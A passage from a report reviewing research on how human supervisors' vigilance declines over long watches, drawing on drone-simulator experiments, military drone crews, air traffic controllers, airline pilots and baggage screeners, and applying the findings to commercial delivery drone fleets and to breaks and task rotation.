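Wohleber and colleagues compared accuracy in each 15-minute block with accuracy in the first. The table gives each change as a number of standard deviations. A minus sign means accuracy fell, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

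| Task and reliability | 15–30 min | 30–45 | 45–60 | 60–75 | 75–90 | 90–105 | 105–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 86.7% | −0.49* | 0.37* | −0.81* | −0.07 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28* |
| Counting, 60% | −0.95* | −0.28 | −1.05* | −0.40* | −0.10 | −0.39* | 0.11 |
| Tanks, 86.7% | −0.79* | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.47* | −1.02* | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| Tanks, 60% | −0.29 | 0.05 | −0.62* | −0.53* | −1.04* | −1.99* | 0.17 |

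The clearest decline is in the last row. With poor automation, accuracy on the tank task held steady for about 45 minutes, was low for the next hour and recovered in the final 15 minutes. With better automation, it was clearly low for only 30 minutes of the second hour. Counting performance was worst in the first hour and close to its starting level for most of the second.

A decline that begins after 45 minutes is late by laboratory standards. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that light work may deplete attentional resources slowly, so the shortage appears only after about an hour and only on the more demanding task. They also suspect that motivation fell, because from about 45 minutes students let more images time out unopened.

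The early changes in accuracy are hard to explain by fatigue of any kind, because tired people do not usually recover for 15 minutes and then get worse again. Accuracy fell in all four rows between 15 and 30 minutes, then returned to about its starting level or higher in three of them. On the counting task, it fell again in the next block in both groups.

Differences between the images could explain this pattern. Each block contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so one extra mistake lowered a student's score by more than ten percentage points. The fixed flight routes make it likely that every student saw the same images in the same order. If so, a block with several difficult images would lower everyone's accuracy. Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge that the number of events and the software's reliability also varied from block to block.

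That also weakens the evidence for a late decline. Between 75 and 90 minutes, accuracy on the tank task fell by about one standard deviation in both groups, which could mean that those images were unusually hard. The largest drop, 1.99 standard deviations between 90 and 105 minutes, is harder to dismiss because it occurred almost entirely in the group with poor automation. But the two groups received different recommendations, so the automation's mistakes in that block may have been particularly misleading. Showing each student the images in a different order would have separated the effect of time from the effect of the images.

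Students could see on the map how close the aircraft were to the end of their routes, and Wohleber and colleagues attribute the final recovery to a last burst of effort. Accuracy in the last block was above its starting level in all four rows, which could reflect that effort or an easy set of images.

Accuracy here is a single percentage that combines strikes students wrongly authorised with strikes they wrongly refused, so it cannot show whether their sensitivity fell or their criterion moved.

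### Falling reliance on automation

On Wohleber and colleagues' tank task, students confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations as the session went on, particularly when the software was right only 60% of the time. At the start they accepted its advice more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more, since confirming a recommendation takes less effort than checking it. In an earlier simulator study, fatigued drivers had been more likely to switch on automated driving.

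Some of this decline may be due to learning, since a student who has seen the software make a dozen mistakes has good reason to accept its advice less readily. But learning should lower acceptance only to the software's true accuracy, and it does not easily explain why reliance also fell among students whose software was right 86.7% of the time.

Wohleber and colleagues propose that students treated the recommendation as one more thing to evaluate and, as they tired, saved effort by ignoring it. Reliance and accuracy did not decline in parallel, so declining reliance is at most part of the reason for the mistakes.

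Fleet supervisors could make a similar error after an alert. For example, if an aircraft loses its link and the software recommends the standard lost-link procedure, a tired supervisor might overrule this sound plan because judging it seems like extra work. Discussions of automation usually warn of the opposite error, accepting every recommendation. The experiment gives some reason to watch for both, though a delivery fleet would not use software that is wrong four times in ten.

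### Questionnaires after the session

The students rated their workload fairly low, at about 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, and slightly higher when the automation was less reliable. Their engagement, a mixture of energy, motivation and concentration, fell by 1.31 standard deviations over the two hours. Distress did not change, although it usually rises in laboratory vigilance tasks. Worry rose only among students with the less reliable automation.

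People can therefore lose interest in light work even when it gives them something to do every half minute. This matters for companies that hope to keep supervisors alert by giving them small routine jobs.

Students who reported more distress left more images unopened during the second hour. Those who also had poor automation made more mistakes on the tank task. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that distress may have worsened performance, but the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so they may have felt distressed because they knew the last hour had gone badly. Personality scores did not predict performance.

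### What the students had to notice

Every image in the two main tasks appeared in a queue, so the student knew it needed attention and only had to open it in time and judge it correctly. This resembles an alerted anomaly in a fleet, such as when the software reports a lost link and the supervisor decides what to do. The decline on the tank task is evidence that such decisions can worsen with time on watch.

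Unidentified aircraft were the closest equivalent to an anomaly that triggers no alert. A red symbol appeared on the map 48 times, for ten seconds each time, with no software alert. Detection of these symbols would have measured vigilance more directly, but the article analyses only the counting and tank tasks.

### Acting on each detection

Wohleber and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that did measure the detection of warnings. In Gunn and colleagues (2005), people watched for threat warnings during a simulated search for targets with uncrewed aircraft, and detection declined over 32.4 minutes. In a follow-up by Parsons and colleagues (2007), people could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and detection no longer declined.

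Acting after each detection could help by interrupting the routine of watching, by showing the watcher at once that they have achieved something, or by restoring some of the control that Hancock thinks monitoring jobs take away. Comparing the two experiments cannot show which of these explanations are correct.

All of them require detections to be fairly common. Fleet supervisors can already act on what they detect, for example by recalling aircraft 12 when its battery drains too fast. But with one unalerted anomaly in 125 shifts, they would have the chance to do so only about twice a year, which is too rare to sustain attention. A company could instead ask supervisors to confirm every departure or landing, but confirming normal events can itself become mindless.

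Acting on events also did not prevent a decline in accuracy among the students in Wohleber and colleagues' experiment. They confirmed or overruled a recommendation for every image they opened, and the tank task ended in a decision about a strike. But their accuracy declined only after 45 minutes, by which time Gunn and colleagues' session would have been over, so acting on events may postpone a decline without preventing it.

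### Four hours with little to do

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined how people behave when a mission requires very little of them. Software failures spoiled the data from nine of the 39 participants. The remaining 30 were between 19 and 32 years old. About 43% of the participants had military experience.

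Each person supervised two surveillance aircraft, an armed helicopter and a boat. The mission was to search a map for hidden targets, classify and track them, and approve missile launches against hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one target emerged in each of the four hours. An automated planner assigned the vehicles and prompted the person to review a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. A command centre occasionally sent a message with a question or a request to search some area.

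Three participants sat in the same room, each with a separate mission. A second screen gave them internet access, and they had snacks, magazines, phones and one another's company. Hart filmed them throughout. Everyone received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

Hart measured workload as the share of the session in which a person was planning, identifying a target, approving a launch or dealing with a message. Watching did not count. The mission required this work for an average of 1.9% of the four-hour session, or four and a half minutes. Participants spent 11.4% of the session on it, or 27 minutes.

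Most of the difference came from work they created for themselves. On average, they requested about 190 extra schedules and created about 180 extra search tasks, or roughly three additions every two minutes. The groups with prompts every 10, 20 and 30 minutes were equally busy.

That result defeated one of Hart's aims, which was to test the Yerkes–Dodson law. Under this law, performance is best at a moderate workload and drops when a person has too little or too much to do. Because all three groups experienced the same workload, comparing them could not show how performance changes as workload decreases.

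The extra work had mixed effects. Busier people found targets and destroyed hostile ones faster, but their target tracking fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point of busy time, because changing the schedule disrupted the planner's assignments. Bored supervisors of a delivery fleet might cause similar disruption if the display let them, for example by rerouting aircraft already on good routes.

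### Where people looked

Hart used the films to sort each person's time into three states. Directed attention meant only watching or using the display. Divided attention meant looking at it while also eating, stretching or talking. A distracted person was not looking at it.

Participants spent 34% of the session in directed attention, 22% in divided attention and 44% distracted. Reading, phone use, email, homework and similar activities alone took up 29% of the session.

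Directed attention declined over the session, taking up about 46% of the first hour, 34% of the second, 27% of the third and 29% of the fourth. These percentages follow from the session average and the differences between hours, which Hart reports. The small rise in the fourth hour could easily be chance.

Hart describes this decline as a loss of vigilance, but it is weaker evidence of that than a fall in detections would be, because people can look without noticing and can notice a great deal in a quick glance. The mission provided no good measure of detection, since one new target an hour gave each person too few to show a trend, and Hart did not report the scores hour by hour. The films do show that the opportunity to detect an unalerted event shrank during the first three hours.

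How distracted operators become seems to depend heavily on who takes part. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested timed chimes in four-hour sessions on the same simulator. Their nine MIT students were distracted only 12% of the time. Attention was nearly the same in sessions without the chimes, so the chimes do not explain the difference. The later participants were on average less prone to boredom than most people, and each had a webcam pointed at them. An employer could not safely predict a supervisor's habits from either group.

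### Reaction times that "decreased"

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) is a later account of the four-hour experiment. According to its abstract, reaction times to events generated by the system "generally decreased across the 4 h", as did the ability to maintain directed attention.

Taken literally, "decreased" reaction times mean that people responded faster as the hours passed. That could happen if they became more practised with the planner while losing interest in watching it. But the phrase may instead mean that they responded more slowly, since the wording groups reaction times with a loss of attention, as if both had become worse, and some writers use "decreased" loosely for poorer performance.

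Hart's average times, presumably in seconds, were 8.6 for responding to a prompt from the planner, 19 for answering a message and 21 for creating a requested search. These averages cover the whole session, so they do not show whether responses slowed down or sped up, and the sentence in the abstract is not good evidence for either. Even a clear result would apply only to events that operators were alerted to, because the planner's button blinked and messages arrived with a tone.

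Hart found that people with more required work responded more slowly to messages and search requests. Part of this relation may come from how Hart measured work. Someone who reads and answers slowly keeps the message box in use for longer, so the same number of messages counts as more required work for that person.

### Good scores from distracted people

Hart ranked the participants by how many targets they found and destroyed and how quickly they did so. A perfect score was 0, the worst possible was 8, and the average was 2.2. The eight best performers differed widely in how they spent their time:

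| Rank | Score | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, sat in a silent room and hardly spoke. The man in second place spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant. He turned to his display about 42 times an hour, did what was needed, and resumed the argument.

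Published figures differ for how much of the time he was distracted. Hart's table gives 37%, and the text of the thesis gives nearly 40%. Mkrtchyan and colleagues report 45% distracted and 37% directed, with the same 18% divided. They have almost certainly swapped the distracted and directed figures.

Mastracchio and colleagues write that he was distracted for almost a third of the experiment, and that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third. In Hart's table, only three of the top five exceed a third. The difference is not simply rounding, and the later article may rest on a new coding of the films or a new ranking. The figure to use for Hart's own analysis is 37%.

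The operator's success depended on how long events lasted. He glanced at the display 42 times an hour, or about every 86 seconds. A battery that drains too fast for ten minutes would be visible during about seven glances. A 20-second warning would coincide with a glance only about a quarter of the time, if the glances were brief and evenly spaced. Looking away for a minute and a half has little effect in a simulation where vehicles take an hour to cross the map.

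Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that switching attention efficiently can keep distraction under control. Most of the evidence describes people who happened to do well. Hart ranked participants by performance and then compared the best with the rest. Mkrtchyan and colleagues used chimes to prompt people to switch attention in a regular cycle. Scores did not improve, but the nine participants were seldom distracted to begin with.

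Luck probably affected the ranking too. The vehicles searched on their own, so a distracted participant could score well if an aircraft happened to pass near a target early. Participants had only two hostile targets to destroy, and Hart acknowledges that the targets' number and movements were not properly matched between participants.

Across the whole group, people with more directed attention tended to score better, although the correlation of 0.37 narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who did best against hostile targets were distracted 41% of the time, compared with 56% for those who did worst. Distraction seemed to hurt performance on average, but the table of top performers shows that someone can be distracted and still do well.

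### Personality and experience

MIT News reported that, according to a personality survey, conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the four-hour study. Hart's thesis mentions no such survey and suggests adding a psychological profile if the study is repeated. Mkrtchyan and colleagues did use a personality survey, and found a marginal relation between conscientiousness and performance among nine people in the sessions without chimes. The news report may have combined the two experiments. Wohleber and colleagues studied 131 students and found no relation between performance and any of the five traits they measured, including conscientiousness. The case for choosing supervisors by personality is therefore weak.

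Military experience is a more interesting possibility, since six of Hart's eight best performers had it. If 13 of the 30 participants had military experience, at least six of them would be in the top eight by chance only about 5% of the time. Hart noticed this pattern after the fact, among many others, so it needs to be tested with new participants.

### Vigilance and workload

Several experiments with these simulators studied only workload. Before the four-hour sessions, the MIT group had 33 people run the same kind of mission in ten-minute sessions, with ten targets and a prompt to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. At the slowest rate, even people who generally followed the prompts replanned more often than they were prompted to. The experiment shows that people dislike having too little to do, but its sessions were too short to measure vigilance over a long watch.

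Hart concludes that people can do at least as well with little work as with a moderate amount. More than a third of the people in the quiet sessions destroyed every hostile target, and nobody in the busy sessions did. But the quiet sessions had two hostile targets in four hours, while the busy ones had five in ten minutes. Five people in the quiet sessions destroyed neither target.

Lin and colleagues (2018) used the same simulator as Wohleber and colleagues but with a much heavier workload. Students became less accurate, left more images unopened and used the automation less. These effects of overload may apply to a supervisor steering aircraft around a storm, but they are weak evidence of how a supervisor with an empty alert panel would perform.

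Rann and Almor's 2025 multitasking experiment examined sustained attention in a driving simulator, with no fleet to supervise. Participants spent only 12 minutes on two tasks, and accuracy on Wohleber and colleagues' tank task began to fall much later than that, so the experiment's mixed results cannot show what would have happened in a longer session.

The table compares these experiments. A dash means that Wohleber and colleagues' summary of an experiment omits the detail.

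| Study | Participants | Vehicles | Duration | Events | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunn and colleagues | – | Uncrewed aircraft | 32.4 minutes | Threat warnings | Vigilance | Detection declined |
| Parsons and colleagues | – | Uncrewed aircraft | – | Threats that people could destroy | Vigilance | No decline |
| Wohleber and colleagues | 131 students | 4 aircraft | 2 hours | About two a minute | Accuracy of decisions on alerted events, over time | Decline after 45 minutes on the harder task with poor automation, then recovery |
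| Hart | 30 people | 3 aircraft and a boat | 4 hours | A prompt every 10, 20 or 30 minutes; four targets; messages | Workload, and time spent looking | Directed attention fell from about 46% to 29% |
| Earlier MIT experiment | 33 people | 3 aircraft and a boat | 10 minutes a session | A prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds; ten targets | Workload | People replanned more often than asked at the slowest rate |
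| Lin and colleagues | Students | Several aircraft | – | More demanding than in Wohleber and colleagues | Workload | Overload reduced accuracy and use of automation |
| Rann and Almor | 123 people | One simulated car | About 12 minutes | Short or long intervals between stimuli | Sustained attention during multitasking | Results differed between measures |

### Applying the simulations to a fleet

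The students in Wohleber and colleagues' experiment earned course credit and would never do the job again. Professional supervisors have more training and more to lose by missing a failing aircraft, which could make them perform better. But they also learn from experience that nearly every alert is harmless and nearly every reading is normal, which could make them less vigilant. Students don't acquire that expectation in two hours. The experiment may therefore overestimate or underestimate any decline in professionals' performance.

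Short sessions can miss a decline that starts late. Molloy and Parasuraman found no decline over half an hour among people who only monitored a simulated aircraft's engines, but decisions on the tank task began to worsen only after 45 minutes, so a half-hour session could have missed a similar decline. Hart's four hours cover half of an eight-hour shift, and the decline in directed attention seemed to level off after the third hour. It is unknown whether people would stay at that level until the eighth.

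The most serious difference is event frequency. With poor automation, Wohleber and colleagues' students received a wrong recommendation every two and a half minutes. In the fleet example, an unalerted anomaly occurs once in 1,000 hours on watch, about 24,000 times less often. Even the better automation made errors 8,000 times as often as these anomalies occur. The experiments do not support any rule for extrapolating across such a gap, so their accuracy scores cannot provide a detection rate for a real supervisor.

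A person with an image to judge every minute also has a reason to keep looking at the screen that a person with an empty alert panel lacks. Hart's participants had far fewer events and created hundreds of extra tasks. Software plans the routes at Wing and Zipline, so supervisors there have fewer tasks to invent and may turn to their phones sooner.

The main experiments here also used only four vehicles, while Wing may put 32 aircraft under one supervisor for paid deliveries. Doubling a small team of vehicles in a simulator might add interesting work, but in a fleet of 32 similar aircraft, each extra one mostly adds another line reading "normal" to the status list.

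Some findings from these simulations probably apply to real fleets. Supervisors' performance can worsen over time even when they have several vehicles and several duties, so a company can't assume that varied work will prevent the decline. People with little to do look away for long periods, and they do so more after the first hour. The duration of a fault therefore matters, because a supervisor who glances at the display every minute or two can still catch a slow battery drain but may miss a brief warning that comes without an alert.

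A direct test would have each participant monitor 20 simulated aircraft for an eight-hour shift, with a single unalerted anomaly in either the first hour or the last. It would need about 164 participants to confirm a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%. Testing three people at a time, as at MIT, would take 55 sessions, and participants would still know that an experiment probably contains something to detect.

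## Studies of people who monitor for a living

Mackie argued in 1987 that psychologists should not assume that a decline they measure in the laboratory also happens at work, because people who monitor for a living, unlike laboratory volunteers, take breaks, switch between duties and know the job from long experience. Researchers can check his objection against evidence on military drone crews, air traffic controllers, airline pilots and baggage screeners, but only the screeners' work produces regular counts of what people detect and miss.

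### Military drone crews

In 2005, crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada operated Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock, in three shifts of eight and a half hours. A pilot controlled the aircraft and a sensor operator worked its cameras. Because the system was highly automated, much of the job was monitoring.

Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, tested 28 people who monitor for a living: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff. Before and after a shift, each person took a ten-minute reaction test in which numbers appeared on a small display at random intervals of one to ten seconds, and the person pressed a button each time. Everyone also did mental arithmetic, and the pilots flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator.

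| Measure | Change from before the shift to after it |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Fastest tenth of reactions | 7.1% slower |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower |
| Reactions longer than half a second | No significant change |
| Correct sums per minute | 5.1% fewer |
| Error in airspeed (pilots) | 185% larger |
| Error in altitude (pilots) | 16% smaller |
| Error in heading (pilots) | No significant change |

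A simple reaction takes roughly a quarter of a second, so a slowdown of 10.9% is less than 30 milliseconds. That delay would make no practical difference to a supervisor who has ten minutes to notice a draining battery. The slowdown matters only as a sign that people were less alert by the end of the shift.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the slower reactions to more frequent lapses of attention rather than a general slowing, but their results suggest the opposite. The number of lapses (reactions longer than half a second) did not change significantly over the shift, and even the fastest reactions became slower.

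Time on watch can explain only part of the change. Reactions slowed most on the night shift, while the fastest reactions on the day shift hardly changed. If the length of the watch were the only cause, reactions should have slowed by similar amounts on all three shifts. Time of day and hours awake probably account for the difference, but two tests per shift are too few to determine how much of the slowing remains after accounting for them. No one recorded what the crews detected or missed during their missions.

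The simulator result is more suggestive. The pilots' display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but the pilots had to work out the rate of change in airspeed themselves. Only their performance on the airspeed task declined. Practice may have hidden the effects of fatigue on the other two tasks. A supervisor who compares aircraft 12's battery level with a remembered figure also has to work out a rate of change that the display does not show, and late in a shift, performance may decline first on that part of the job.

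Eleven of the 12 pilots and eight of the 13 sensor operators rated the work at least moderately boring. Crew members with higher boredom scores tended to react more slowly both before the shift (a correlation of 0.43) and after it (0.42), but they did not slow down more than their colleagues during it.

*A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 people from a drone squadron and from a squadron that flies radar surveillance aircraft with the crew on board. The drone squadron was more fatigued, but its maintenance staff, who do not monitor flights, were as tired as its crews. Workload or a shortage of staff, which both groups shared, is a better fit for that result than hours of watching a screen.

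The drone squadron later had its pilots change shifts monthly instead of weekly. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators a year after the change and found that fatigue had not fallen (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers*, 2008). They blamed understaffing, because the squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station and the Air Force command in charge required 12.

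About 41% of those 66 people reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the control station during a period of high boredom. The researchers had written that question themselves and had not validated it, and it asked people to estimate their chance of dozing off, not to report whether they had. But someone asleep would miss an unalerted anomaly however long it lasted, so even a much lower true figure would concern a fleet company.

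According to Thompson and colleagues, Barnes and Matz (1998) had Army drone operators work flights of either three hours or eight to ten hours. On the long flights, operators were worse at detecting and recognising targets at night, and they reacted more slowly. On the short flights, working at night made no difference. The study was small, but it suggests that long flights and night work do more harm together than either does alone. A company that flies around the clock, as Zipline has proposed to do near Dallas–Fort Worth, would then have most reason to worry about long night shifts.

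Other military research relies on tests away from the job. *Cognitive Performance Analysis of Deployed US Army Unmanned Aerial Surveillance Operators*, for instance, follows nine soldiers through a 90-day deployment using sleep records, physiological data and cognitive tests. Such data can show that operators are deteriorating, but not whether they miss more of what appears on their screens.

### Air traffic controllers

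An air traffic controller's radar screen resembles a fleet display. It shows many aircraft, nearly all behaving normally, and the controller has to spot the rare pair on a collision course. But controllers also talk to pilots and give instructions, so they have much more to do than a fleet supervisor.

Early experiments on complex monitoring of this kind, by Shaw (1955) and by Kidd and Kinkade (1959), found no decline over time, but later work for the FAA found one. According to Thompson and colleagues, participants in studies by Thackray and Touchstone (1988) and Schroeder and colleagues (1994) monitored a simulated traffic display for two hours, becoming slower to detect conflicts and missing more of them as time passed. These experiments show that a display full of moving aircraft does not prevent a decline. They do not answer Mackie, because the participants were volunteers with no experience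 as controllers.

Experiments with air traffic controllers have focused on what happens when they monitor traffic without controlling it. Gouraud and colleagues describe one by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers passively watched recorded traffic and were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, by Willems and Truitt, controllers who only monitored were slower to answer questions about the traffic and remembered less of it as the number of aircraft grew. These results suggest that a trained person can perform poorly from the start once automation has taken over the active work, as it has for a fleet supervisor, but they do not show how performance changes with time on watch.

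Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, had professional controllers manage highly automated traffic for 45 minutes in a simulation based on real flights at Munich. (The abstract reports ten controllers, but the methods section reports fourteen.) They could classify changes in the controllers' vigilance from electrical activity at the scalp with up to 84% accuracy. This is indirect evidence that vigilance changes in professionals too, but a brain signal doesn't show how many conflicts a controller would have missed.

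The relevant measure of a vigilance decrement in records of real errors is the number of errors per hour worked, not the total. Della Rocco, Cruz and Clemens (1999) found that controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after taking over a position, and that nearly half came within the first 30. These findings seem to contradict the decrement, but they are counts. If every session lasted exactly an hour, half of all working time would fall in the first 30 minutes, so about half of the errors would fall there even if the risk never changed. The peak in the first 15 minutes has a similar weakness, because every session includes that period but only the longer ones continue past an hour.

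Part of that early peak may still be real. Kidd and Kinkade found that controllers performed markedly worse in the first five minutes after taking over, presumably because they needed time to learn where everything was. A fleet supervisor who takes over 20 aircraft in mid-flight would face the same problem.

Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, include reduced alertness during quiet periods among the usual forms of attentional failure in controllers, which fits the theories of underload. But a control centre that is quiet for most of the day could have most of its errors in light traffic even if errors were more frequent per hour in heavy traffic. To show that quiet itself causes errors, researchers would need the hours worked at each level of traffic as well as the number of errors.

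Aich and colleagues reviewed 34 studies on measuring or predicting controllers' vigilance. In 26 of them, physiological signals changed with vigilance or time on task. About two-thirds of the studies recruited professional controllers, but only four used data from real shifts or realistic settings. One of the four is the Munich simulation, and another consists of two case studies. The most substantial of the four, by Li and colleagues (2021), relates the alertness of 57 participants to actual safety occurrences and traffic volumes.

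The review cannot show whether controllers' detection declines at work, because Aich and colleagues selected studies for their methods of measurement and prediction. Still, the lack of field data they document is striking for a profession that psychologists have studied since the 1950s. The reason they offer is that logs don't record lapses of attention, so an investigator can see that two aircraft came too close but not where the controller was looking.

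### Airline pilots

On a long flight, the autopilot does most of the flying and the pilots check that it is doing what they intended. Casner and Schooler (2015), who used thought probes and found that pilots daydreamed under automation, also examined how well airline pilots monitored over time. Unlike laboratory volunteers, the pilots did not get worse over long periods.

Other tasks frequently interrupted the pilots' monitoring, and they then missed events. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered. They often kept their daydreaming to moments when a lapse would do no harm, but if no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed events. Gouraud and colleagues add that mind wandering led pilots to forget reports that their instructions required.

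The pilots provide the best support for Mackie among the four occupations, since they were experienced, had varied duties and showed no decline over time. But their strategy depended on knowing roughly when the next event was due. A pilot descending towards a set altitude can tell that nothing needs checking for another minute. A fleet supervisor can time a daydream around a scheduled landing, but cannot predict when a battery will start to drain too fast.

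Gouraud and colleagues cite a study by Mosier and colleagues of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which 77% of the incidents that involved suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. In anonymous questionnaires that Gerbert and Kemmler gave to German aviators, vigilance failures were the largest contributor to human error. Both results concern incidents that people chose to report, and the 77% applies only to incidents in which over-reliance was already suspected. "Vigilance failure" here means failing to notice something at any point in a flight, which is broader than a decline with time on watch.

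The best-known case is Northwest Airlines flight 188. On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 from San Diego to Minneapolis flew more than 100 miles past its destination, and its crew did not answer the radio for over an hour. The two pilots had been using laptops and discussing the airline's crew-scheduling system. They realised where they were after a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time, then turned back and landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that conversation and activities unrelated to flying had distracted them from monitoring the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight.

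That finding describes distraction. The pilots stopped looking, as Hart's participants often did in the four-hour drone simulation, rather than watching the instruments for an hour and gradually losing the ability to read them. Low workload may have made the laptops more attractive, but the case cannot establish that, since many crews have equally quiet flights and reach their destinations. A single flight, examined because it went wrong, also cannot show how often such lapses happen or whether they become more common later in a flight.

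This case shows how the argument that a lasting signal is safe can fail. The displays showed the aircraft's position throughout, but a lasting signal helps only someone who keeps glancing at the display. Two experienced professionals, each with a colleague beside them, failed to do so.

### Baggage screeners

Baggage screening is the closest of the four jobs to a laboratory vigilance task. X-ray images arrive one after another, threats are very rare, and the screener has to decide about each bag. Airports can also measure detection routinely, because software inserts fictional threats into some of the images.

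Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found that screeners detected fewer threats as a session went on, which is a vigilance decrement in trained people doing their real job. Buser and colleagues did not find a comparable fall in a four-month field study of screeners.

Pace is a likely reason for the difference. Both teams considered how fast screeners had to work as well as how long they had been working. As in the event-rate experiments, an unbroken stream of bags could cause a decline that a slower stream does not.

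The way sessions end may also contribute. In an experiment, everyone stops at the same time, but a session at an airport may run long because the queue is long. The last minutes in the data would then come disproportionately from busy periods, and detection would seem to fall with time when crowding was the cause. A sound comparison has to follow the same screeners at the same pace early and late in a session.

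Neither result applies directly to fleet supervisors, because a screener has to clear each bag as it comes. The test images also make threats more common, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

### Breaks, varied duties and experience

Mackie was right that laboratory vigilance curves poorly predict performance at work. The airline pilots showed no decline over time, and the results for screeners were mixed. However, some of his three protections are better supported than others.

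Breaks do little to prevent a fast decline in vigilance. Screeners work under time limits, but Meuter and Lacherez found that their performance still declined within a session. If the decline happens as early as it does in the laboratory, a break after half an hour comes too late to prevent most of it, though it may restore performance for the next session.

Varied duties seem to help more, and they probably explain much of the difference between Casner and Schooler's pilots and volunteers in the clock test. But they also caused many of the pilots' misses, because each new task took attention away from monitoring. Extra duties for fleet supervisors are therefore safest when the supervisors can stop them at once and when they do not coincide with alerts.

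Experience teaches people what to look for, but there is little sign that it helps them stay attentive. The pilots and sensor operators at Nellis had an average of 628 flying hours on the Predator, and most of them were bored. Professional air traffic controllers were poor at finding conflicts in traffic they could only watch. Both groups may still have done better than novices would have, so a proper test would compare experienced and inexperienced people on the same monitoring task.

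Hancock and Warm disagree over the same question. Wohleber and colleagues point out in *Vigilance and Automation* (2019) that the display features Hancock blames for the decrement may be absent at work, which would support Mackie's view. Warm expects automation to cause a decrement even with a good display. The four occupations suggest that both can be right, depending on how much of the job automation leaves to the person. Airline pilots still have checks to make and a landing to prepare. A supervisor whose software plans the routes, flies the aircraft and reports most faults keeps few of the duties that Mackie thought would protect people from the decrement at work.

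### Commercial drone fleets

No drone company or aviation regulator appears to have published data on how often fleet supervisors detect anomalies, how long they take to do so, or whether either changes during a shift. No public incident report seems to examine a supervisor's time on watch as a possible cause. In the related field of air taxis, Aich and colleagues found no study of vigilance in the controllers who would handle them.

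Nobody has a reason to report an overlooked anomaly if the aircraft lands normally, so the lack of reports is not evidence that supervisors perform well.

Drone companies could still learn more than air traffic organisations can, because each aircraft continuously sends readings to the ground. If a company stores these readings, an analyst can later search them for batteries that drained too fast and check whether anyone reacted. This would reveal some of the problems that supervisors missed and ordinary incident records omit, but not obstacles that no sensor registered, such as a crane or a marquee.

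To measure a vigilance decrement, a company would need to keep several records together:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| When each anomaly first became visible in the readings on the supervisor's display | To measure delays and find anomalies that nobody reported |
| Whether and when the software gave an alert | To separate alerted anomalies from unalerted ones |
| When the supervisor first responded, and how | To separate slow detection from slow decisions |
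| Every recall or diversion of a sound aircraft | To count false alarms, and so distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion |
| Start of the watch, breaks, handovers, time of day and hours awake | To separate time on watch from sleepiness and from the first minutes after a handover |
| Hours that supervisors worked at each stage of a watch, and the number of aircraft in flight | To turn counts of misses into rates |

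The last row is the easiest to overlook. If most supervisors go home after six hours, few misses will occur in the eighth hour, even if that hour is the most dangerous. Companies that pooled their records would also have to describe anomalies the same way, so that a "battery fault" meant the same thing at Wing and Zipline.

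## Trials of breaks and task rotation, and the rules on duty time

If supervisors miss more anomalies as a watch goes on, the obvious remedy is to shorten the watch, then let them rest or move them to other work. Both options require more staff, and at each change someone who has not been watching the fleet takes over.

### Rest in mid-watch

In his clock test, Mackworth had men alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, instead of watching for two hours straight. Their detection rate in the later half hours stayed close to that of the first, so the breaks restored roughly the ten percentage points that men on an unbroken watch had lost by their second half hour.

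The rested men probably declined again within each spell, but an average over half an hour doesn't show how soon. Teichner estimated that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. If so, a supervisor back from a break would lose much of the benefit in that time, and one long lunch in an eight-hour shift would do very little for detection.

Mackworth's timetable is also expensive because it takes two people to cover one clock. His result does not show whether 15 minutes of rest, or five, would have worked as well. In the early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people sped up more after a long interruption than after a short one, which suggests that a company would lose some of the recovery if it shortened breaks.

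### A change of task

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused*, argued that watchers may not need rest. They proposed that a goal held in mind unchanged for a long time fades, just as people stop noticing a constant sensation such as the feel of their clothes. Briefly pursuing a different goal should then revive the first one.

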